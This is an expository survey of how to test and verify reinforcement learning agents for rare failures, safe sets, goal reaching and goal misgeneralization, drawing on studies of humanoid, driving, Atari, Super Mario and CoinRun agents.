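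If $f(x)$ is the probability of failure from start state $x$, the variance of the estimate depends on the sum of $p_0(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$ over all start states. This sum is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. Uesato and colleagues used their predictor in place of the unknown $f$, drawing start states from $p_0$ and keeping each one with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes for the humanoid instead of 510,000, and 750 for driving instead of 11,000. These reductions, 34-fold and 14-fold, are much smaller than those for the search, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure while a search needs to find only one failure.

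The estimate becomes less accurate if the tester overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose the tester suspects only one of the two bad cells, starts half the runs there and spreads the rest over the other 97. The second bad cell then comes up on average once in 194 runs. A batch of 100 runs misses it about 60% of the time, giving an estimate of around 1.0%, half the true rate. In the remaining batches, each failure from the overlooked cell adds 2 percentage points to the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and addresses it for language models, where the estimate can fall far below the true rate even when the tester sees many failures.

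### Rare failures in 2026

That paper is motivated by scale, because if more than a billion people run agents continuously, a failure probability of one in a billion could still produce many failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) has a lower target, language models that are right 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, confirming that with random questions would take about 300,000 correct answers in a row. The paper reports that failures concentrate in some regions of the space of test questions, so its method repeatedly shifts sampling towards those regions. It also draws some questions from the original distribution, which limits the importance weights. If a tenth of the questions come from the original distribution, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

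*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) moved the search for failures from academic driving programs to a commercial system for autonomous trucks. Two learned search methods found them there, while random testing found none. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds guarantees that hold after a finite number of samples, so a tester can certify a set of start states up to a stated failure probability and confidence.

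*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) uses predicted failures to train robots as well as to test them. As a robot improves, it fails in fewer randomly chosen training scenarios, so a predictor selects riskier ones to train a specialist policy. In most tasks, this policy takes over only when the predicted risk is high. Failure rates fell by 59–67% for walking and object handling, and by 8–25% on benchmarks for robots that follow written instructions.

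These reductions in failure rate are large, but a policy that fails a third as often still lacks the property. Concentrating training on rare cases can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. In a small classification experiment, He and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size. The first covered ten groups of ordinary cases and one group of exceptions, and the second covered one group of ordinary cases and ten groups of exceptions. On the nine groups of exceptions found only in the second set, accuracy was 45.4% with the first set and 77.2% with the second. On ordinary cases, accuracy was 92.4% with the first set and 70.8% with the second.

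### Return and success at different stages of training

Developers usually watch the mean return during training and keep a version that scores well. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Reliability rose and fell from one version to the next, so the last version was not a safe choice. Random testing did little to identify a better one, because 36 of the 50 versions never failed during it. Their estimator found a version that failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

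Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, provide newer data on reaching a goal. For each task, they ran three versions of a neural policy, with low, middling and high returns, 100 times each. All rewards in the three tasks below are zero or negative, so a return closer to zero is better.

| Task | Version | Mean return | Runs that ended in the goal |
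|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Low | −1,096 | 0% |
| Pendulum | Middle | −703 | 0% |
| Pendulum | High | −341 | 77% |
| Cart and pole | Low | −1,156 | 8% |
| Cart and pole | Middle | −884 | 90% |
| Cart and pole | High | −625 | 92% |
| Underwater vehicle | Low | −5,824 | 5% |
| Underwater vehicle | Middle | −2,983 | 1% |
| Underwater vehicle | High | −539 | 100% |

On the cart and pole, return and success rose together. On the other two tasks, the return improved greatly between the first two versions, but the policies did not reach the goal more often. (The drop from 5% to 1% is within the noise of 100 runs.) A developer who saw only the returns could not have told these cases apart.

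The wrapper in the paper's title switches between the neural policy and a simpler controller that reliably reaches the goal. On the pendulum, the simple controller had a mean return of −373 and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The best neural policy had a slightly higher return, −341, but failed to reach the goal in 23 runs. The difference in return is within the noise. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a failure only bound the simple controller's failure rate at about 3%.

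The results are more extreme in a fourth task, where a robot can collect a treasure on its way to a goal. One setting of the wrapper gave a mean return of 34.28 with a success rate of 100%, and another gave 34.03 with a success rate of 6%. However, these returns do not match the reward formula that Malaniya and colleagues print. Under that formula, the treasure adds 50 points and the trip to the goal subtracts more than 30, so every successful run would return less than 20. The experiment must have used a different reward, which makes these results hard to interpret.

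### Can a large penalty put the property into the reward?

If the reward doesn't reflect the property, a designer can change the reward, for instance by subtracting a penalty $K$ from any run that violates the property. This works in principle in a finite environment, because there are finitely many deterministic policies, so those that violate the property have a smallest probability of violation, $p_{\min}$. If the average return of a violating policy exceeds that of a policy with the property by at most $G$ before the penalty, then any $K$ above $G/p_{\min}$ makes every violating policy score worse than every policy that has the property.

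Penalties also help in practice. Malaniya and colleagues trained comparison policies with a penalty that grew while more than 5% of runs missed the goal. The middle versions of these policies reached the goal in 70%, 96%, 100% and 95% of runs on the four tasks, while policies trained with the ordinary reward did so in 0%, 90%, 1% and 3%.

But the designer has to know $p_{\min}$ to choose $K$. If the rarest failure happens once in 110,000 runs and the possible gain is 1, the penalty has to exceed 110,000. An infinite penalty avoids the calculation, but when every policy has some chance of failing, they all score minus infinity and the score can't rank them.

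A penalty affects training only when a failure occurs. The humanoid and the racing car already received large penalties for falling and crashing, and they still failed. If a humanoid falls once in 110,000 episodes, another 300,000 episodes would contain, on average, fewer than three falls to learn from.

Nor does the penalty make the average a better test. In 99.1% of evaluations with 1,000 random episodes, the humanoid never falls, and its measured return is the same whether the penalty is ten or ten million. Large penalties actually make the mean harder to estimate. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality), the number of runs that guarantees an error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is

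$$n \ge \frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

where $a$ is the range of possible returns. If a penalty widens the range from 1 to 1,000, the guarantee takes a million times as many runs.

Discounting weakens penalties that come late. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 1,000 at step 1,000 subtracts only 0.04 from the return. Discounting can also make an unreliable policy optimal. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, and can take a route of 30 steps that always gets there or one of 10 steps that fails 10% of the time. Without discounting, the long route is better, with an expected return of 1 against 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short route is better, with 0.81 against 0.74, and it would remain better with a failure rate of up to 18%.

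Liveness properties such as "eventually reach the goal" pose a further difficulty because no particular step violates them. The designer has to add a deadline before there is a step at which to apply a penalty.

### Requirements that no reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). Given a finite environment, a discount factor and a set of acceptable deterministic policies, they asked whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. They proved that for some sets no such reward exists, regardless of how policies are trained or tested.

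In one of their examples, an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. To see the problem in a simple case, suppose that the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the total discounted reward from always choosing action 1 or action 2 in the first state, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the same for the second. The acceptable policies score $x_1+y_2$ and $x_2+y_1$. If both are optimal with score $V$, then

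$$(x_1+y_1)+(x_2+y_2) = (x_1+y_2)+(x_2+y_1) = 2V$$

The two terms on the left are the scores of the unacceptable policies, which use the same action in both states. Neither can exceed $V$, so both must equal $V$. The unacceptable policies are therefore optimal too.

A Markov reward can't express the rule "always move in the same direction" on a grid, for a similar reason. Four policies follow the rule, one for each direction, but any Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes other policies optimal.

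Another of their examples is closer to the problem of missed start states. If two policies differ only in a state that no run ever visits, they have the same return under every reward. A designer may care how the policy acts in that state, perhaps because users will later start the system there, but the return doesn't measure it.

The result depends on using a single number as the reward and a fixed description of the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that it concerns rewards that are Markov in the same states as the environment. A designer who adds the robot's last move to the state can reward the robot for repeating that move. Rewards made of several numbers also avoid the problem, since *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

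An algorithm from Abel and colleagues finds a suitable single reward in polynomial time if one exists, and otherwise reports that there is none. They tested it on a small slippery grid with a goal and a fire. The two acceptable policies never risked slipping into the fire. With the constructed reward, a standard learning method quickly found one of them. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned policies slightly different from the acceptable ones.

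This shows that a well-designed reward can encode caution. But the algorithm takes as input a full model of the environment and the set of acceptable policies, so someone must already know which policies are acceptable. The reward also may not work in another environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

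### Rewards for temporal-logic formulas

Some temporal-logic requirements translate exactly into rewards. If a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula, the designer can record progress on the formula in the state and give a reward of 1 when a run satisfies it. The expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula. Yang and colleagues use this kind of translation to show that agents can learn such requirements with guarantees.

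Their proof that no such guarantee is possible for other formulas also gives a minimum number of samples. In the two-button example, where a press has an effect with probability $p$, an algorithm that must find a near-optimal policy with probability at least $1-\delta$ needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, this is about $2.3/p$. It resembles the rule of three because both come from the chance $(1-p)^N$ that an event with probability $p$ does not occur in $N$ attempts. Yang and colleagues also ran several published learning algorithms with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy 90% of the time rose steeply as $p$ fell.

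Many of these algorithms replace the formula with a reward that has an adjustable parameter, such as a discount factor. The best policy for the reward is also best for the formula only as the parameter approaches a limit. Yang and colleagues conjecture that an agent can learn the adjusted objective with guarantees at any fixed setting, but those guarantees would apply to a slightly different requirement than the formula expresses.

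### When the average is the right measure

An average is the right measure when errors are frequent, tolerable and roughly additive. If a robot vacuum cleaner misses a patch of floor in 3% of runs, its owner cares about how much dirt it leaves behind over a year, which a few hundred runs are enough to estimate well. Requiring that it never miss a patch would rule out a good machine.

Some invariants matter little. On the slippery floor, for example, revisiting a cell may add only a step or two to the robot's path. A failure from a start state that nobody will ever use is harmless. And if every policy has some risk of failure, no policy can meet a requirement that no run fail.

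Rare disasters are harder to classify. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, a car company decides that one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. This is a calculation of expected value, so the company can still use an average as its goal. Measuring that average is difficult because, by the rule of three, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below one per 100 million miles.

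The average also remains valid only if the start distribution stays the same. If users or attackers can choose where a run begins, they can repeatedly start from a failing state, however rarely it came up in testing.

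## Staying inside a safe set

Many safety requirements specify a set of states, the safe set, that an agent must never leave. On the grid, the safe set is every cell except the pit. A tester can tell from a single state whether the robot has left the safe set, but a proof that the robot never leaves it must cover every step of every run, however long.

### Four sets on one grid

Suppose a conveyor belt covers the three cells to the left of the pit, (7,1), (8,1) and (9,1). The belt carries the robot one cell to the right, whatever move the robot chooses. The rest of the floor is deterministic and the arrows are the same as before. Every run starts in (4,1), so the robot drives up column 4 and then right along the top row to the goal.

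| Set | Number of cells |
|---|---|
| The safe set (every cell except the pit) | 99 |
| Cells from which some policy can stay out of the pit forever | 96 |
| Cells the robot visits | 16 |
| Column 4 and the top row | 19 |

The safe set includes the three belt cells, where the robot is not yet in the pit but can no longer avoid it. The robot can still avoid the pit from the other 96 cells in the set. The safe set and this 96-cell subset depend only on the grid, while the 16 visited cells also depend on the policy and the start cell.

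Column 4 and the top row together form an inductive invariant, which is a set that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and that no step of the policy leads out of. No step leads out of this set because the arrows in column 4 point up, those in the top row point right, and a robot in the goal stays there.

Papers use different terms for these sets. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) compares learned sets with the "maximal safe set", which on this grid is the 96 cells. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), the safe set is the larger set of states that are not yet unsafe, and a subset that the policy's steps never leave is a "feasible region".

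### Why one step is enough

Let $S_0$ be the set of start states, $S_{\text{safe}}$ the safe set and $f_\pi(s)$ the state that follows $s$ under policy $\pi$. A set $I$ is an inductive invariant if

$$S_0\subseteq I,\qquad I\subseteq S_{\text{safe}},\qquad s\in I\;\Rightarrow\; f_\pi(s)\in I$$

If the environment is random, every possible next state must be in $I$.

Such a policy is safe forever, by induction. The start state is in $I$. If the state at step $t$ is in $I$, so is the state at step $t+1$, because $I$ is closed. Every state of the run is therefore in $I$, and every state in $I$ is safe. This means a tester who has a candidate set only needs to check single steps.

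Conversely, every safe policy has at least one inductive invariant, the set of states it visits. That set contains the start states, it is safe by assumption, and every state that follows a visited state is also visited. A large environment has too many visited states to list, so in practice we need to find a larger invariant with a simpler description, such as "column 4 or the top row".

A condition can be true on every run and still not be inductive. "The robot is not in the pit" is true on every run from (4,1), but it is not closed under the policy's steps, because (9,1) satisfies it and the policy moves from there into the pit. The robot never reaches (9,1), but the condition doesn't exclude that cell, so a one-step check finds a counterexample that does not occur on any run from (4,1).

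The tester can fix the condition by strengthening it. Excluding (9,1) moves the problem to (8,1), and excluding (8,1) moves it to (7,1). Once the tester has excluded all three, the condition is "not in the pit and not on the belt", which is inductive. A robot that goes back and forth forever between the two corner cells also satisfies this condition, because it is safe even though it never reaches the goal.

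Many verification tools check a weaker property. According to Marzari and colleagues, the most mature ones check only whether the policy picks a forbidden action in some region of inputs, such as "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, and ignore where the action leads. A policy could pass any such check on the belt and the robot would still end up in the pit. Marzari and colleagues also point out that small errors can accumulate into a violation even if each decision is robust on its own. Checking an inductive invariant accounts for the environment's response, but it requires a model of the environment.

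### Bad states and boundary states

Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call a state bad if every policy that starts there reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action in it can lead to a bad state. On the grid with the belt, the bad states are the pit and the three belt cells. The five boundary states are the three cells above the belt, the cell above the pit, and (6,1), from which a move right leads onto the belt.

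One can find the bad states by working backwards from the unsafe ones. All four moves from (9,1) lead to the pit, so (9,1) is bad. All four moves from (8,1) lead to (9,1), so (8,1) is bad too, and (7,1) is bad for the same reason. The process stops at (6,1), because a robot there can still move up.

*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses a stricter standard for safety. It counts a state as unsafe if no policy can rule out failure, even if some policy would probably survive. The two definitions agree on a deterministic grid. But if the belt worked only half the time, a robot in (9,1) that tried to move up would escape with probability 1/2. The cell would then be unsafe by Schmalz and Jain's definition but not bad by Tappler and colleagues'.

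Working backwards from the failure states takes time proportional to the number of transitions, but it failed on Schmalz and Jain's test problems, which had up to 80 integer variables with values up to 70. The program ran out of memory while listing the failure states, before it could start working backwards. Their faster algorithm starts from a candidate policy and tries to prove it safe, changing any decisions it finds lead to failure. It often succeeds quickly because a small cycle of states that avoids failure is enough to prove safety. It settled almost every case within a second.

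This kind of algorithm helps a tester decide whether a policy is to blame for a failure. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, count a failure against a policy only if another policy could have avoided it with certainty. A crash counts if the car accelerated towards a wall, but not if another vehicle hit it unavoidably. They then look for the decision responsible, which they call a fault. A fault is an action that can lead from a state where failure is avoidable to one where it isn't. Every run that starts where failure is avoidable and ends in failure contains at least one fault.

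On the slippery grid without a belt, the only arrow that can lead into the pit is the upward arrow in (9,1), where the robot may slip to the right. If that arrow pointed left, the robot could only slip up or down, and the outer wall is below. This change removes the risk of the pit from all 98 start cells and raises the success rate from 99.85% to 100%.

### Boundary states in Super Mario Bros.

Boundary states are good places to start a test because a single wrong action there can make failure unavoidable. Tappler and colleagues started tests from such states for agents that play *Super Mario Bros.*, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level from left to right. A state is unsafe if Mario loses a life in it.

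A search program without a neural network first plays the level. It tries one action after another, and whenever Mario dies, it goes back to the most recent state with an untried action. The route that completes the level is the reference run. The program records a state on this route as a boundary state if the search had to abandon a branch that started there. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training the agents took several days on a cluster.

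Because the game may respond randomly, the search repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has probability 0.1, the calculation behind the rule of three gives 22 repetitions for a 90% chance of seeing it. That 90% applies to each rare outcome separately, although Tappler and colleagues present it as the confidence of having visited any reachable state. If a level had 20 such outcomes, the search would find all of them only about 13% of the time.

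Each test replays the reference run up to a boundary state and then hands control to the agent for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario dies. The reference run continued from the same state to the end of the level, so survival was possible. But the search used only two moves, so it may have abandoned some branches that an agent with more moves could have survived, and some recorded states may not be true boundary states.

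The three agents used the same learning method, a version of deep Q-learning, but had different sets of moves. One could only run and jump to the right. Another could also walk slowly in both directions, and the third could not go left but could press up and down. After 80,000 training episodes, the agent with two moves failed about 10% of the tests at boundary states, and the one with the most moves failed about 38%. The tester chose the start states for their difficulty, so these are not the failure rates of ordinary runs.

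The agents had the least trouble at the boundary states near the beginning of the level, which they had met most often in training. Starting the agents slightly before or after a boundary state revealed failures that starting them exactly at it did not. On the game's second level, even the safest agent failed almost every time at several boundary states.

Reward and safety were related but not equivalent. Across agents and stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and mean reward was −0.7. Among the fully trained agents, the safest also had the highest reward. After 20,000 episodes, however, the safest agent had the lowest reward, possibly because an agent that makes little progress meets few dangers in 40 steps.

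The penalty for losing a life was 25 points, compared with a maximum gain of 5 points per step. Tappler and colleagues suggest that this penalty may have been too small. Their discount factor of 0.9 shrank it further, so a death 20 steps ahead subtracted only 3 points from the return. The researchers also trained agents with rarer rewards and the same penalty, so that dying would matter more. In all but one comparison, these agents failed more often, possibly because they had learned the game less well.

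Later work has produced several competing search methods. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares five of them with random testing on two simple control tasks and a driving simulator. The crashes the methods found also helped make the agents more robust and train monitors that predict danger.

### Forty-three properties of Atari games

In an earlier study, *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) checked many safe sets at once. They wrote 43 safety properties for games on the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. (The paper gives the number of games as 31 in its introduction and 30 in the section that defines the properties.) Some properties are general, such as never losing a life. Others are specific to one game, such as not letting the gun overheat in *Assault* or not stepping off the court in the basketball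 game *Double Dunk*.

The rules of these games are hidden inside an emulator, a program that imitates the console, so the researchers could not reason about them directly. But the games are deterministic once started, and so were the agents. The only randomness came from a common testing practice in which the agent does nothing for a random number of frames at the start. The 30 possible waiting times give 30 start states and therefore 30 possible runs, and the researchers ran all of them. A property that held on all 30 runs therefore held on every run in scope, so they did not need the rule of three.

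The researchers limited each run to five minutes to save time, so they did not test whether an agent would stay safe indefinitely. They also left out other common sources of randomness, such as a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action.

Their program decided whether a state was safe by reading the number of lives, the score or the colours of particular pixels. The researchers warn that the pixel rules took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

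They ranked 29 training methods by their scores on Atari games and chose four of the best for which trained agents were available: A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. They added DQN, an older method, for comparison. All five methods date from 2018 or earlier. Some had more than one implementation, so there were seven agents and 301 combinations of agent and property.

In 72 of these combinations, or 24%, the agent kept the property on all 30 runs. Four properties were kept by all seven agents, and 24 were broken by all seven. Some agents kept the remaining 15 and others broke them. IQN had the most safe runs, but no method stayed safe on even half of its runs. Safety also varied noticeably between two DQN agents that differed only in their implementation.

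Most agents either kept a property on all 30 runs or broke it on all 30. A DQN agent broke 26 of the 43 properties on every run, and the IQN agent broke 21. These counts do not fit the paper's conclusion, which calls the remaining violations relatively rare. The humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes, but a handful of ordinary runs would have exposed most of the Atari failures if anyone had checked for them. An agent's score does not show whether it kept a particular property.

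The correlation between reward and the share of safe runs was 0.69. Higher-scoring agents tended to be safer, but reward accounts for just under half of the variation in safety, as measured by the square of the correlation.

### Why agents broke easy rules

Giacobbe and colleagues singled out two kinds of property that a good agent should satisfy. A property is shallow if every violation results from recent actions, meaning that the agent could still have stayed safe at some point in the 10 frames before the violation. Overheating in *Assault* is shallow because the agent can always prevent it by briefly not firing.

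A property is minimal if an agent has to satisfy it to score at least 10% of what a human scores. An example is hitting at least one pin with each throw in *Bowling*. This property isn't shallow, because the ball misses hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss.

Three of the four properties that all agents kept were minimal, but at least one agent broke each of three shallow properties, and all seven let the gun overheat in *Assault*. The agents probably learned whatever the score required. They could not score in *Bowling* without hitting any pins, but they could score well in *Assault* even if the gun sometimes overheated. When the researchers added a shield, a program that looks five steps ahead and blocks actions that lead to a violation, two agents kept all the shallow properties but scored only slightly higher, so training had given them little incentive to learn to keep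 these properties themselves.

The researchers call their choice of properties "highly subjective", and the headline numbers depend on it. One property counts every throw in *Bowling* that isn't a strike as a violation, which tests for perfection more than safety. Adding ten more properties like that one would probably have raised the number of properties that every agent broke from 24 to 34. The share of broken properties therefore doesn't measure how unsafe Atari agents are in general.

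The 15 properties on which the agents disagreed are stronger evidence. If one agent kept a property from all 30 start states, the others could have kept it too, so their failures were avoidable in Jain and colleagues' sense. For most of the 24 properties that every agent broke, the study does not establish whether any policy could have kept them for a whole run. Overheating is an exception, because an agent can avoid it by not firing.

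### Proving a safe set for a finished policy

Enumerating runs works for 30 start states but not for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously. Researchers instead look for an inductive invariant, often with a second neural network that learns to describe the set, for example as a barrier function. The method in *Enumeration-Guided Training* starts with a deliberately small candidate set, searches it for counterexamples and periodically tries to prove that it is closed. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* also covers checks that need less computation because they use sample runs, but these establish safety only with high probability and for a limited time.

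Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a regulator who receives a finished neural controller and may not change it. An existing verification tool can prove that one step of the system takes every state in a box (a range of values for each variable) back into the same box. By the induction argument above, a system that starts in the box then never leaves it. But the closed sets of a neural controller are rarely boxes, so Song and colleagues train an additional, invertible network that distorts the state space until a closed set looks like a box. They prove closure in the distorted space and then map the box back to the original space.

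This approach found a closed set for each of the 45 trained controllers tested. For comparison, a method that normally adjusts the controller while it searches found none when the controller was held fixed.

| Task | State variables | Controllers | Median size of the closed set, compared with the size experts wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 73% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 20 | 39% |
| Aircraft with vertical take-off | 6 | 5 | 0.02% |

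The aircraft's closed sets are thin as well as small. Each variable's range is between 16% and 135% of what the experts wanted, but the typical set fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box that contains it. If an operator chose start values within those ranges one variable at a time, the combination would almost always fall outside the set. The aircraft might still fly safely from there, but the proof would not cover that starting point.

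Besides closure, a safety proof requires the regulator to check that the set contains no unsafe state. The proof applies to a mathematical model that moves in discrete time steps, so the model has to be accurate, and a real machine needs an additional bound on how far it can stray between steps.

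## Reaching the goal from every start state, and the cycles that prevent it

A robot can stay in its safe set forever without reaching its goal. Ensuring that it arrives requires the liveness property that the run from every start state in scope satisfies $\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal}$, meaning it eventually reaches the goal. Whether a policy has this property depends heavily on which start states are in scope.

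### Which start states "every" covers

Suppose the policy's arrows on the grid without the belt point up and then right, except in (1,1) and (2,1), where they send the robot back and forth, and the owner always starts the robot in (4,1).

| Scope | Does the policy always reach the goal? |
|---|---|
| The start state that the owner uses, (4,1) | Yes |
| Every solvable state | No: it fails from (1,1) and (2,1) |
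| States the robot may be in after someone moves it two cells sideways | No: from (4,1), it can end up in (2,1) |
| Larger grids | Undefined: the policy has no arrows for the extra cells |

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) uses every solvable state as the scope. This leaves out states from which no policy could reach the goal, such as the belt cells, so a tester doesn't blame the policy for an unavoidable failure. However, finding out which states are solvable can be as hard as solving the problem from scratch.

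Disturbances matter because a policy controls only its own actions. A policy that never enters a bad state by itself may still be unable to leave one after a person, a gust of wind or a faulty motor puts it there.

The widest scope covers new instances, which are versions of a problem with a different layout or more objects. The rule "go up to the top row, then right" works on an empty grid of any size with the goal in the top right corner. A neural network can also produce an action for a layout it has never seen, but the action may be bad.

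### Agents that learned a place instead of the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed what can happen when the scope widens after training. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right end.

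The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places, and the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies, but it had learned to go right instead of to fetch the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization.

Even a test of every training level would have missed the problem, because in all of them an agent that goes right also gets the coin. Rare failures in training therefore don't explain this result.

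A maze agent rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese behaved similarly. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and afterward the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, the agent learned to find a yellow line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

More varied training helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the CoinRun result and showed that an agent trained with coins only in the rightmost 20% of the level also found them in the rest of it.

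A small share of varied levels isn't always enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most $\alpha$ in mean return. If training stops once the mean return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, it can therefore produce this agent whenever $\alpha\le\epsilon$. In the paper's experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels needed about 10% of those levels to expose the wrong goal in two games, and about 1% in a third.

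Their alternative is to train on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return is far below the best policy's. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of the corner, however rare those levels are. It has no regret in unsolvable levels, because no policy does better there. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a deterministic agent with zero regret in every level of a deterministic game reaches the goal in every solvable level. Steinmetz and colleagues test this requirement.

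The most advanced version of this method learned the right goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing. But it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each level. When it used an estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to find coloured shapes, some of them on two goals in succession, and then had each agent choose between the objects in 276 pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem suggests. Features of the first goal still attracted agents after they had trained on the second. A tester who knows only the last stage of training may therefore not know what the agent will look for in a new maze.

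### A run reaches the goal, gets stuck or enters a cycle

Once the scope is fixed, a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment with finitely many states can fail in only two ways. Each of its runs does exactly one of the following:

- It reaches the goal.
- It gets stuck in a non-goal state where no further step is possible, such as the pit.
- It enters a cycle of non-goal states and repeats it forever.

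To prove this, let $N$ be the number of non-goal states, and suppose that a run neither reaches the goal nor gets stuck. It then continues forever through non-goal states. Its first $N+1$ states can't all be different, so $s_i=s_j$ for some $i<j$. Since nothing is random, the same state always has the same successor, so $s_{i+1}=s_{j+1}$, $s_{i+2}=s_{j+2}$ and so on. The run repeats the same $j-i$ steps forever.

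A policy therefore succeeds from every start state exactly when it can reach no non-goal state that is stuck or on a cycle. A run that reaches such a state fails. If no such state is reachable, every run reaches the goal within $N$ steps because it never visits a state twice. A simulator with a step limit of $N$ can thus determine whether a run eventually reaches the goal.

The stuck states include any state where the policy has no usable action, which can happen if the policy is a list of rules and none of them applies.

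*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) gives a version of this theorem for planning problems, where a policy may allow several next steps. A policy solves a problem exactly when it is closed (it always has a next step while the goal is still achievable), safe (it never enters a state from which the goal is out of reach) and acyclic (it has no infinite runs). Bonet and Geffner point out that acyclicity is hard to enforce because it is not a local property. A tester can check whether the policy has a next step by looking at one state, but a cycle may run through thousands of states that each look fine on their own.

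### Two good choices that never arrive

Steinmetz and colleagues give the smallest example of this. It has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. In each, action $b$ leads to the goal and action $a$ leads to the other state. Steps carry no penalty, and only reaching the goal counts.

Choosing $a$ in $s_1$ is optimal if the policy chooses $b$ in $s_2$. By symmetry, choosing $a$ in $s_2$ is optimal if the policy chooses $b$ in $s_1$. So if a policy chooses $a$ in both states, each choice belongs to some optimal policy, but the policy moves back and forth between $s_1$ and $s_2$ forever.

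The usual equations of reinforcement learning don't reveal the problem. Let $V(s)$ be 1 if the policy reaches the goal from $s$ and 0 otherwise. Each state must have the same value as its successor, which gives

$$V(s_1)=V(s_2),\qquad V(s_2)=V(s_1)$$

Both true values are 0, but setting both to 1 also satisfies the equations. An algorithm that has settled on 1 would make no further corrections.

Discounting breaks the tie. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a reward of 1 for entering the goal, $b$ is worth 1 and $a$ at most 0.99, because $a$ delays the reward by a step, so choosing $a$ is now a mistake in both states. But the difference is only 0.01, so a neural network that overestimates $a$ by slightly more than that will still choose it.

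Because of such cases, Steinmetz and colleagues count a state as a bug if the policy fails from it but another policy would succeed, whether or not the first action is at fault.

Conversely, a policy can make many poor choices and still succeed, so the share of correct actions is a poor substitute for checking whole runs. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), language models wrote neural policies for several small tasks. Two of the policies for a transport task chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, yet they reached the goal with the highest possible probability because their mistakes were in states that didn't affect the result.

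### Forward and backward sets

A program can look for stuck states and cycles without following each run separately. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, use two sets. The forward set contains every state that the policy can reach from the start states. The backward set contains every state from which the policy is certain to reach the goal. The policy succeeds from every start state exactly when

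$$\text{forward}(\pi)\subseteq\text{backward}(\pi)$$

The program builds the forward set by beginning with the start states and repeatedly adding the successors of states in the set until no new ones appear. It builds the backward set by beginning with the goal and repeatedly adding every state whose possible successors under the policy are all in the set already. A state on a cycle is never added, because each state on the cycle can be added only after the next one.

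On the grid, the backward set grows from the goal for 17 rounds and then stops at 97 cells, which are the goal and the 96 good start cells. If the robot may start anywhere, the forward set has 99 cells. It includes (1,1) and (2,1), which are not in the backward set, so the test fails. If every run begins in (4,1), the forward set contains only the 16 cells on the robot's route. These are all in the backward set, so the same arrows pass the test.

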